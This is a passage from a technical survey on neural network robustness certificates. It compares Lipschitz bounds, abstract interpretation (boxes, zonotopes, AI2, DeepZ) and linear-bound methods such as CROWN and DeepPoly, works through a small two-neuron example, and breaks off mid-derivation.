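# Abstract interpretation and SMT solving as ways to certify neural networks without Lipschitz bounds

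## Robustness certificates and how a Lipschitz bound supplies one

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same label to every input in some region around a known input. People want such proofs because a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can change the label a trained network gives it. Testing cannot rule out such changes, since even a tiny region contains far more inputs than anyone could try. A certificate therefore has to come from reasoning about the network's weights.

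One way to do that reasoning is to bound how fast the network's output can change as its input moves, which is called a Lipschitz bound. Abstract interpretation, first developed for checking ordinary programs, passes a whole set of inputs through the network at once and computes a set that contains every possible output. SMT-based verification uses a solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. The formula describes an input that breaks the property, so if it has no solution, the property holds. The Lipschitz method is the simplest of the three, so it is the natural baseline for judging the other two.

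### Networks and adversarial examples

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each layer takes a vector z, computes Wz + b for a fixed matrix of weights W and a fixed vector b, and then applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to every entry of the result. A neuron is active when the input to its ReLU is positive; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. The last layer skips the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Once you fix which neurons are active, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so the whole network computes a single affine function. A ReLU network is therefore made up of affine pieces, possibly an enormous number of them, joined where some neuron switches on or off.

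We can't prove an image classifier correct the way we can a sorting program, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Albarghouthi (2021) makes this point in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, then turns to properties that we can define. Robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the answer, is the most studied of these because it makes sense for almost any network.

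Real networks are often not robust to small changes in their input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found a tiny one for every sample on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Their comparison with random noise shows that sampling is a poor substitute for proof, because adversarial inputs are rare but very close to the original. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

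### What a certificate states

Defining "a small change" precisely requires a norm, which measures how far an input has moved. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is straight-line distance. The max norm, ℓ∞, is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate, so for an image, a bound on it limits how much each pixel may change. In two dimensions, the points within a fixed distance of a centre form a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

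A network is locally robust at an input x0 with radius ε if every input within distance ε of x0 gets the same label as x0. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the largest such ε the maximal safe radius. An attack gives an upper bound on this radius and a certificate gives a lower bound, so an adversarial example at distance 0.3 and a certificate at radius 0.1 together prove that it is at least 0.1 and below 0.3. A network can be robust at x0 and still label it incorrectly, because the definition only requires the label to stay the same.

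The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, so it is positive as long as the predicted class scores higher. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, therefore set up verification as a minimisation problem, finding the smallest margin in the region for each rival. If all these minima are positive, the network is robust there. Finding a minimum exactly can take a lot of computation, but a proof needs only a positive lower bound on each one.

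A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, so even a program that returns "not verified" for every question is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. A verifier that uses a Lipschitz bound is sound but incomplete. When a verifier of this kind fails to certify an input, the user can't tell whether an adversarial example exists or the bound was just too loose.

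### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

Write m(x) for the margin over one rival class, and suppose that some number L satisfies

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of m, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Now start at x0, where the margin is positive, and move to some other point x. The margin cannot fall by more than L times the distance travelled:

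m(x) ≥ m(x0) − L · ‖x − x0‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖x − x0‖ is less than m(x0)/L, so the certificate guarantees the label within that radius. If the margin is 3 and L is 2, every input less than 1.5 from x0 gets the same label as x0. With several rival classes, one computes a radius for each and keeps the smallest.

Many papers bound the Lipschitz constant L of the full score vector instead of the margin's constant, which adds a factor to the radius formula. The factor is needed because a change in the score vector can lower the winning score and raise a rival's at the same time, so the margin can change by more than the vector does. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the general version: with the p-norm on both inputs and scores, the safe radius is the margin divided by 2^(1 − 1/p) · L. The factor is √2 for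 the Euclidean norm and 2 for the max norm. One can avoid it by treating the subtraction of two scores as part of the last layer and bounding the margin's constant directly.

The proof is valid only if the value used for L is at least the true constant, though an overestimate shrinks the certified radius. This rules out some otherwise attractive methods, such as CLEVER, which samples gradients near the input and extrapolates to their likely maximum. Luo and colleagues say its estimates are often tight but class it as giving no formal certificate. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so in practice all but small networks need a good upper bound instead.

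### Two ways to bound the constant

The oldest bound, which Szegedy and colleagues derived in the paper that introduced adversarial examples, is the product of the norms of the network's layers. It holds because a linear layer with matrix W can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most the norm of W, and a ReLU never increases a difference. For the Euclidean norm, the norm of W is its largest singular value. For the max norm, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out. The product is easy to compute at any scale, but it can be very large. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the constant can grow exponentially with depth. For example, ten layers of norm 2 allow a bound of 1,024. For AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, Szegedy and colleagues found layer bounds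 between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius below one hundred-thousandth. They noted that a small bound guarantees there are no adversarial examples nearby, but a large bound doesn't show whether any exist.

The product bound holds for any activation function whose slope stays between −1 and 1, such as the absolute value. It is loose partly because it doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) built their method, LipSDP, on that fact in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. For two different inputs to the network, let a be the difference between the values going into one neuron's ReLU and u the difference between the values coming out. The ratio u/a lies between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to u(a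 − u) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative weight, adds them up, and looks for the weights that give the smallest L for which the combined inequality implies ‖output change‖ ≤ L · ‖input change‖. Everything involved is quadratic, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers can find the global optimum.

Fazlyab and colleagues offered three versions, with one weight per layer, one per neuron, or additional weights for every pair of neurons. The pairwise version was supposed to be the most accurate but turned out to be unsound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample, a cosine-like function for which the program accepts an arbitrarily small L. The per-neuron version remains valid, and later work uses it as the reference point. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved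 Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as the least conservative bound available with a polynomial-time guarantee.

The method is slow on large networks. In the original experiments, on a nine-core machine, the per-neuron version took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting a deep network into five-layer blocks and multiplying the blocks' Lipschitz constants, but this reintroduces some of the looseness of the product bound.

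Later methods try to keep most of LipSDP's accuracy without the large program. Syed and Hu show that LipSDP gives the product bound for one particular crude choice of weights. ECLipsE-Fast picks better weights by a formula, layer by layer, with no solver, and Syed and Hu found further formulas that improve on it. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) covers EP-LipSDP, which instead recasts the program as an eigenvalue problem and keeps LipSDP's optimal bound. The gap between the easily computed bound and the more accurate one has therefore been narrowing. How much a better global constant helps is a separate question, which a very small network can illustrate.

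### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The first layer is the same as in an example network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang. The sign of m gives the label, so where m is negative, the margin of the predicted class is −m. Boxes A, B and C are squares centred at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each extends 1 unit from its centre in both coordinates.

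The exact answer is easy to find here because the two ReLU terms always add up to the largest of 0, x1 + |x2| and 2·x1. On A this sum is at most 2, so m is at least 0.5. On B both neurons are active everywhere, so m equals 2.5 − 2·x1 and ranges from −5.5 to −1.5. On C both neurons are inactive everywhere, so m is 2.5. The label holds on all three boxes, so a perfect verifier would certify them all.

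In the max norm, each box is exactly a ball of radius 1. The first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer has the single row (−1, −1). The absolute values in each row sum to 2, so the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4, which allows m to change by up to 4 between the centre of a box and any other point in it. The margin at the centre is only 2.5 for A and C and 3.5 for B, so the certificate fails on all three.

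The true max-norm constant is 2, half the product of the two layer norms. The product is too large because it allows a step of size 1 to move both neurons by 2, which no such step can do. Raising both inputs by 1 raises x1 + x2 by 2 and leaves x1 − x2 unchanged, and raising one while lowering the other does the reverse. The constant can be confirmed by listing the four combinations of active and inactive neurons. The slopes of m are (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 0), and the absolute values in each sum to at most 2. With L = 2, all three boxes pass. The guaranteed margins are 0.5 on A, 1.5 on B and 0.5 on C, and the first two match the exact minimum.

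In the Euclidean norm, both layers have a largest singular value of √2, so the product bound is 2. The corners of each box lie √2 from its centre, so the bound allows the output to change by up to 2√2 ≈ 2.83 within the box. This certifies box B, which has a margin of 3.5, but not A or C, which have margins of 2.5.

The Euclidean constant of 2 is already exact, because m falls by 2 for every unit step to the right inside B, so a better estimate would not help. LipSDP also gives 2, and its argument is short for a network this small. Let a and b be the changes going into the two ReLUs, and u and v the changes coming out. The squared change in m is (u + v)², which is at most 2u² + 2v². The two slope inequalities, each with weight 4, supply the nonnegative terms 4u(a − u) and 4v(b − v). Adding these gives a total of at most 2a² + 2b², which equals 4 times the squared length of the input change.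 Hence m changes by at most 2 per unit of distance.

| Box | m at the centre | Exact range of m | Max-norm product bound (change up to 4) | Euclidean product bound (change up to 2.83) | Exact max-norm constant (change up to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | fails | fails | certifies |
| B | −3.5 | −5.5 to −1.5 | fails | certifies | certifies |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | fails | fails | certifies |

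The two Euclidean failures have different causes. Around A, the disc that covers the box also contains the point (1.41, 0), where m is about −0.33. The label changes inside the disc but not inside the box, so the certificate fails because of the disc's shape. Around C, the function is flat on the covering disc, and the certificate fails only because L reflects a slope on the far side of the input space.

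### Strengths and limits of a single constant

The method's main advantage is that the same constant L works for every input. L has to be computed only once, perhaps overnight, and each certificate then takes one ordinary run of the network, a subtraction and a division. Other verifiers mostly have to start again for each input. A global constant also gives guarantees for inputs that nobody has seen yet, which certificates for test images cannot do.

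The Lipschitz constant is also useful outside classification. Fazlyab and colleagues note that when a network controls a physical system, its Lipschitz constant bounds the controller's gain, and engineers can use that bound in a proof that the whole control loop is stable. The constant also appears in general theorems, such as bounds on how well a trained network will do on new data, and few other robustness measures seem to connect to as much existing mathematics.

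However, the certificate covers only norm balls. It can be converted from one norm to another, but this can weaken the guarantee, and the loss grows with the number of inputs. In the two-input network, the corners of a box were √2 times as far from the center as its sides. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the ratio is √784 = 28, so a Euclidean certificate of radius 1 covers a box that allows each pixel to change by only 1/28. Other properties do not concern a ball at all. Albarghouthi mentions an aircraft collision-avoidance network that should turn right whenever an intruder approaches from the left. That condition applies to a wide range of positions and speeds. Small balls could cover the range, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

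Some architectures have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues discuss the standard attention layer of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, without an upper limit. For ordinary networks that do have a constant, the known bounds tend to be too loose to certify much, as Li and colleagues observe, unless the network was trained to keep the bound small.

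One way to reduce the loss on box C is to bound the slope only over the region of interest. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) does this for the semidefinite method, and its bounds approach the network's actual derivative as the region shrinks. On C the local constant is 0, so the certificate follows immediately. However, a local constant holds only within its region, and computing it requires first finding out which neurons can be active there. For C that means proving that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both stay negative over the box. Fast-Lip, an earlier local method that Luo and colleagues describe, likewise begins by computing a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's input. But anyone who has these bounds can propagate them to the output and bound the margin directly, without computing a Lipschitz constant.

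## Pushing a set of inputs through the network: boxes, zonotopes and AI2

Bounding the margin directly means running the network on a whole region of inputs at once instead of on one input at a time. The theory for this comes from program analysis. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) presented it as a single framework for analysis techniques that had seemed unrelated. It is used to prove facts about every run of a program without running it, for example that an array index stays within the array's bounds whatever the user types.

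Tools of this kind have to approximate, as Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. By Rice's theorem, no automatic tool can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves as it should. A tool must therefore give up full automation, or some class of programs, or completeness. Abstract interpretation gives up completeness by computing a set of behaviours that includes all the real ones and perhaps some that can never happen. If this larger set contains no error, the program has none. If the only errors are among the impossible behaviours, the tool raises a false alarm. Urban and Miné report that Astrée, an analyser that the avionics industry uses on C code, raises very few false alarms on programs of a few million lines.

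In 2018, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied the framework to neural networks in *AI2*. They compare a network to a circuit because it lacks the loops and data structures that make programs hard to analyse, but can be enormous. One could in principle check a ReLU network's affine pieces one by one, so Rice's theorem is not the obstacle. Approximation is useful because there may be far too many pieces to check.

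### Sound rules and why they compose

Let f be one layer of a network, and let T_f(X) be the set of outputs f(x) for all inputs x in a set X. This set is usually infinite, so a computer can't list it. Abstract interpretation instead uses shapes from a chosen family, called the abstract domain, that can each be described with only a few numbers. The simplest family consists of boxes, which are described by one interval per coordinate.

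The abstraction function α turns a set of points into a shape that encloses it, and the concretisation function γ turns a shape into the set of all points inside it. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Abstracting them into a box gives 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3. Concretising that box gives many more points than the original four, including nine with whole-number coordinates.

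An abstract transformer for f is a rule, written T#_f, that takes a shape enclosing the layer's inputs and returns a shape for its outputs. The rule is sound if, for every shape a,

T_f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#_f(a)).

In other words, f maps every point in the old shape to a point in the new shape. Recent work still uses this condition, such as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks that store numbers at reduced precision.

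If the rule for each layer is sound, applying the rules in order is sound for the whole network. Suppose a second layer g follows f, and both have sound rules. Every output of f lies in the shape T#_f(a), and applying g to any point of that shape gives a point of T#_g(T#_f(a)). Applying the two rules in order is therefore sound for the two layers together, and repeating the argument covers networks of any depth. As Albarghouthi points out, it is therefore enough to design a rule for each kind of operation, rather than one for the whole network. The analysis can lose precision from layer to layer, because any impossible points that one layer's rule lets in become inputs to the next.

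The argument relies only on one set containing another. It doesn't assume that f is differentiable or even continuous, and it doesn't need a limit on how fast f can change. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0 has no Lipschitz constant, but it has an obvious sound rule for intervals, which returns 0 if the interval lies below the jump, 1 if it lies above, and [0, 1] if it crosses.

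### Boxes

For boxes, the lowest possible value of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The highest value uses the opposite ends. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. One pass takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network normally.

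The running example is the network m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). On region C, x1 lies in [−4, −2] and x2 in [−1, 1], so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−5, −1]. Both ReLUs therefore output 0, so m is exactly 2.5, which certifies the label. Both Lipschitz product bounds failed on this region.

On B, the two sums lie in [1, 5], so the computed range of m runs from 2.5 − 5 − 5 = −7.5 to 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. The predicted label is unchanged only if m stays negative, so the certificate fails, although the true maximum is −1.5. For m to reach 0.5, both neurons would have to output 1 for the same input. But x1 + x2 equals 1 only at the corner (2, −1), and x1 − x2 equals 1 only at (2, 1). The box includes this impossible pair of outputs because it records an interval for each neuron but not which values occur together. The same problem occurs on A, where each neuron can output anything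 from 0 to 2. The box allows both to output 2 at once, so the lower bound on m is −1.5, although the true minimum is 0.5.

The max-norm product bound of 4 gives the same two failing bounds, 2.5 − 4 and −3.5 + 4. Box propagation over a max-norm ball is never looser than that product bound. To see why, suppose every value in a layer's box is within r of its value at the centre input. After the next matrix, every value is within r times the matrix's max norm of its new central value, and the ReLU step cannot increase that distance. Box propagation does better on C because it takes into account that both neurons are off throughout the region, which a product of norms cannot do.

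### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of how values move together. It writes each quantity as a centre plus weighted noise terms,

c0 + c1·e1 + c2·e2 + … + cp·ep,

where each e ranges over [−1, 1]. Different quantities can share the same noise terms, and the sharing ties their values to each other. The range of a single quantity is still easy to find: it extends from c0 by the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients, in both directions.

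Albarghouthi gives a small example of the difference. A network that adds x to −x always outputs 0. For x in [0, 1], boxes give the output range [−1, 1] because they don't record how x and −x are related. A zonotope represents x as 0.5 + 0.5·e1 and −x as −0.5 − 0.5·e1, so the sum is exactly 0.

An affine layer Wz + b adds no error. Multiplying the zonotope's centre and coefficients by W and then adding b to the centre gives a zonotope that contains exactly the layer's possible outputs.

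This is enough to settle B. Write x1 = 3 + e1 and x2 = e2. The inputs to the two ReLUs are then 3 + e1 + e2 and 3 + e1 − e2. Neither can fall below 1, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. When the output layer adds them, e2 cancels:

m = 2.5 − (6 + 2·e1) = −3.5 − 2·e1.

The range, −5.5 to −1.5, is exact and certifies the label. Both ReLU inputs are negative throughout C, so the rule replaces them with 0 and m is again exactly 2.5.

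Region A is harder because both neurons are unstable there, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive within the region. The graph of a ReLU bends at 0, and no zonotope can represent a bend exactly. Verifiers that use zonotopes differ mainly in how they handle this bend.

### How AI2 handles a ReLU

AI2 first rewrites the network as a chain of conditional affine transformations. Each link is either an affine map or a list of cases, where a case pairs a simple condition, such as xi ≥ 0 or xi ≥ xj, with the function to apply when it holds. A ReLU on one neuron has two cases. It leaves the vector unchanged if that neuron's entry is at least 0, and otherwise sets the entry to 0. Convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in an image, become affine maps followed by ReLUs. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, becomes a list with one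 case per candidate. AI2 then needs only two kinds of rule, one for affine maps and one for lists of cases. Gehr and colleagues prove soundness for every function of this form, including functions with jumps, because the definition doesn't require neighbouring cases to agree where they meet.

To process a list of cases, AI2 splits the shape with an operation called a meet, which encloses the part that satisfies each condition. It applies each case's function to the corresponding piece, then combines the results with a join, which finds a single shape that encloses them all. Both operations usually include extra points, because cutting a zonotope along a plane or taking the union of two zonotopes rarely produces another zonotope.

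The paper works through a layer that computes 2·x1 − x2 and x2 and then applies ReLU to each. The inputs are the four points above, enclosed in the zonotope

x1 = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2, x2 = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3.

After multiplication by the matrix, the first entry is 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3, which ranges over [−2, 2], and the second still ranges over [1, 3]. The second entry is always positive and needs no change, so only the first needs splitting. The meet narrows e2 to [0, 1] in the nonnegative case and to [−1, 0] in the negative case. Setting the first entry of the negative piece to 0 flattens that piece into a line segment. In this example the segment lies inside the nonnegative piece, so the join is the nonnegative piece.

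The last step is to check that the final shape contains only acceptable outputs. To show that the second score is never below the first, AI2 takes the meet of the final shape with the opposite condition, y2 < y1. The property holds if the result is empty. Here y2 − y1 = 2 + e3 − e2, which is never negative, so the proof succeeds. The same shape cannot be used to prove that y1 ≥ 0, although every ReLU output satisfies it, because the meet was too loose and kept points where the first entry is as low as −1.

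Joins are a major source of lost precision, so AI2 can also keep the pieces separate and pass a list of zonotopes through the network. Splitting could double the list at every unstable neuron, so AI2 limits it to N zonotopes. When the list exceeds N, AI2 repeatedly joins the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. Gehr and colleagues report that the running time is polynomial in N, so the user can trade time for precision.

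### DeepZ's cheaper rule

Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced the splitting and joining with a single formula. They had found AI2's general-purpose join both slow and imprecise. Their verifier, DeepZ, first computes the lower bound l and upper bound u of a ReLU's input x. If l is positive, the output is x, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. For an unstable neuron, the output is

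y = λ·x + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)),

where e_new is a new noise term that ranges over [−1, 1].

The rule is sound because μ + μ·e_new covers every value of the gap between ReLU(t) and the line λ·t. The gap is 0 at t = 0 and rises linearly to 2μ at both l and u, and μ + μ·e_new ranges over exactly the interval from 0 to 2μ. The rule encloses the graph of ReLU in a parallelogram whose long sides have slope λ. Other slopes also give sound parallelograms, but Singh and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest area.

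Choosing the parallelogram with the smallest area doesn't guarantee the best bound at the output, but it lets the analysis handle each neuron separately, in time proportional to the number of noise terms. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but rejected this because it would take too much computation. They also give similar parallelogram rules for sigmoid and tanh, which some networks use instead of ReLU.

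On region A, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the ReLU inputs are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Each ranges over [−2, 2], which makes λ and μ both 0.5. The two outputs become

0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3 and 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4,

and subtracting both from 2.5 gives

m = 1.5 − e1 − 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4.

The lower bound is −0.5, which is better than the −1.5 from boxes but still not positive, so the certificate fails. The e2 terms cancel because the zonotope keeps track of how x2 pushes the two neurons in opposite directions. But it loses the link between each ReLU's input and its output's height above the sloping line, because e3 and e4 vary independently of e1 and e2. At the corner (1, 1), the second neuron's input and true output are both 0, but the formula allows any output from 0 to 1. Combining an output of 1 there with the first neuron's correct output of 2 gives m = 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

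| Region | Exact range of m | Boxes | Zonotopes with DeepZ's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 2.5, fails | −0.5 to 3.5, fails |
| B | −5.5 to −1.5 | −7.5 to 0.5, fails | −5.5 to −1.5, certifies |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5, certifies | 2.5, certifies |

The zonotope's upper bound on A, 3.5, is worse than the box's because the parallelogram dips below zero, where no ReLU output can be, while the box stops at zero. As Albarghouthi notes, neither shape contains the other, so a verifier can get tighter bounds by computing both and keeping the better one on each side. Lipschitz bounds aren't always tighter or always looser than these methods either. The exact max-norm constant certified A, where boxes and zonotopes both fail, but on C it guarantees a margin of only 0.5, while boxes and zonotopes find the true value of 2.5.

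How much precision a zonotope loses also depends on the rule used for unstable neurons. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) analyze the same two neurons with both inputs between 0 and 1. Only x1 − x2 is unstable, so only one new noise term appears. They set its coefficient and the offset to 0.5, which bounds the sum of the two outputs by 3. DeepZ's formula would set both to 0.25 and give a bound of 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so both bounds are sound.

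### What AI2 and DeepZ proved in 2018

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on regions that are not norm balls. In their brightening region with parameter δ, each pixel whose brightness is at least 1 − δ can take any value from its current one up to 1, independently of the others, and the remaining pixels stay fixed. For one image of an 8 with δ = 0.085, 84 of the 784 pixels can change, which allows more than 10^1154 different images even at ordinary computer precision.

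Such a region is a box with the original image at one corner and zero width in most dimensions, so a single zonotope represents it exactly. A Lipschitz certificate centred on the image would need a norm ball big enough to cover the region, and that ball would also include images in which the other 700 pixels change or the bright ones get darker.

The experiments used ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085, this made 60 properties per dataset. The largest convolutional network for each dataset had about 53,000 neurons. AI2 took at most a minute and a half on the MNIST network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 network. On both, it proved every property at the smallest δ and at least one at the largest.

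Zonotopes usually did much better than boxes. On the MNIST convolutional network, boxes proved nothing once δ reached 0.025, while zonotopes proved eight of the ten properties at both 0.025 and 0.045. On a fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. The gap was narrower on the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, where boxes proved 25 and zonotopes 35, and it disappeared on the CIFAR-10 convolutional network at the two largest values of δ. Small differences mean little, because each setting used only ten images and one image changes a result by ten percentage points. Gehr and colleagues did not report results for general polyhedra, which are more precise than zonotopes, because the analysis took several days on even the smallest networks.

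Gehr and colleagues also ran the fully connected MNIST networks through Reluplex, a complete verifier built on an SMT solver, with a limit of one hour per property. Up to about 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished within minutes and proved roughly the same properties as AI2. Beyond that, it often ran out of time. On six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with lists of up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. On nine layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. AI2 needed a few minutes at most on these networks. Without the time limit, Reluplex often ran for more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had already proved.

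The timings are for different jobs, though, because AI2, unlike Reluplex, can stop without an answer. Reluplex also found counterexamples to some of the properties on the nine-layer network, which AI2 cannot do, so some of the 15 properties that AI2 left unproved there may be false.

In another experiment, Gehr and colleagues used AI2 to compare three ways of training networks to resist attack. The region was a line from an image in the direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method, a standard way to construct adversarial examples. A line is a zonotope with one noise term. Over 20 images, AI2 could certify an average distance of 0.026 along the line for an ordinarily trained network. Two of the defences raised this only to 0.031 and 0.042. The third, which trains on examples from a stronger, multi-step version of the attack, raised it to 0.209. These proofs cover only one direction per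 image, so they don't rule out adversarial examples elsewhere.

DeepZ's tests used ordinary max-norm balls around the first 100 test images of each dataset. On a small MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was considerably faster and more precise than AI2. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, which bounds neurons by linear functions of the input, and ran up to 2.5 times faster. In its main result, DeepZ verified 97% of the images at radius 0.1 on an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden neurons, averaging 133 seconds per image.

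That network was trained with DiffAI, a method designed to make networks easier to verify, so the 97% is weak evidence about ordinary networks. The result also depends heavily on the radius. On another DiffAI-trained MNIST network, with about 35,000 hidden neurons, the share of images verified fell from 97% at radius 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3. The average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds, because a larger region makes more neurons unstable and each of them adds a noise term. On CIFAR-10, DeepZ verified half of the images at a radius of just 0.006.

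Better software has since applied the same rules to much larger networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran DeepZ's analysis on an image classifier with 558,000 neurons and box propagation on one with 13.6 million. Both analyses finished, but this doesn't mean their bounds were tight enough to certify anything.

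## Linear bounds that track how neurons depend on each other

DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Two groups improved on this within a few months of each other by giving the lower line its own slope. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) developed CROWN from ideas in optimisation in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, while Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) developed DeepPoly from program analysis in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. The two methods are so close that Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) treat them as equally precise in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

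### Two lines for each neuron

Let z be the input to an unstable ReLU, with lower bound l and upper bound u. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line can be a·z for any slope a between 0 and 1, because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. DeepZ uses a = u/(u − l), which makes the two lines parallel. CROWN and DeepPoly use 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with slope 1, so they use slope 1 when the neuron's range is mostly positive and slope 0 when it is mostly negative.

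Keeping both lower lines, 0 and z, would be more precise. Together with the upper line they form a triangle, which is the tightest convex enclosure of a single unstable ReLU (a shape is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points). Singh and colleagues keep only one lower line because the next step substitutes these lines into each other, and an expression containing p neurons with positive weights, each with two possible lower lines, would have 2^p possible lower bounds.

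### Substituting back to the input

The lines turn into a bound on the margin m by a procedure called back-substitution. To get a lower bound:

1. Write m as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. This gives a linear function of the ReLU inputs that is never above m.
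3. Replace each ReLU input by its formula in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's own inputs are left.
5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the region. For a max-norm ball of radius ε, the minimum is the value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Other norms have similar formulas.

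An upper bound uses the same steps with the two lines swapped.

Most of the precision comes from step 3, where terms can cancel. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one class score ranges over [1, 5.5] and the other over [0, 2]. Subtracting the ranges gives a lower bound of only −1 on the difference. However, the second score is also a term in the first, so it cancels if the difference is written as one expression before substituting. The lower bound then rises to 1, which proves that the first class always scores higher on the inputs being checked.

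The lines for a neuron depend on its l and u, so a verifier has to run the whole procedure for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before it can bound m. Zhang and colleagues put this at order k²n³ operations for k layers of n neurons each. An ordinary run of the network takes about kn² operations, so the analysis takes roughly as long as running the network once per neuron. Users can save time by stopping the substitution a few layers back and using the intervals there, but the bounds lose some precision. Better software has also helped. Singh and colleagues' 2026 program completed both box propagation and DeepPoly on a network of 13.6 million neurons.

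Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, which uses the same parallel lines as DeepZ. They averaged the certified max-norm radius over 100 images, each tested against one randomly chosen rival class. CROWN raised the average radius by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100, on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and by 26%, to 0.0017, on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. It took roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin, at 4 and 17 seconds per image. Fast-Lip, which bounds a local Lipschitz constant, certified only 0.0026 and 0.00008 on these networks. CROWN also works for sigmoid, tanh and arctan, where its two lines are tangents and chords of the curve.

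### The running network on region A

On regions B and C of the running network, m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), no neuron is unstable, so back-substitution is exact and certifies both. Region A is the case that defeated boxes and zonotopes. Both ReLU inputs range over [−2, 2] there, which makes the upper line 0.5·z + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

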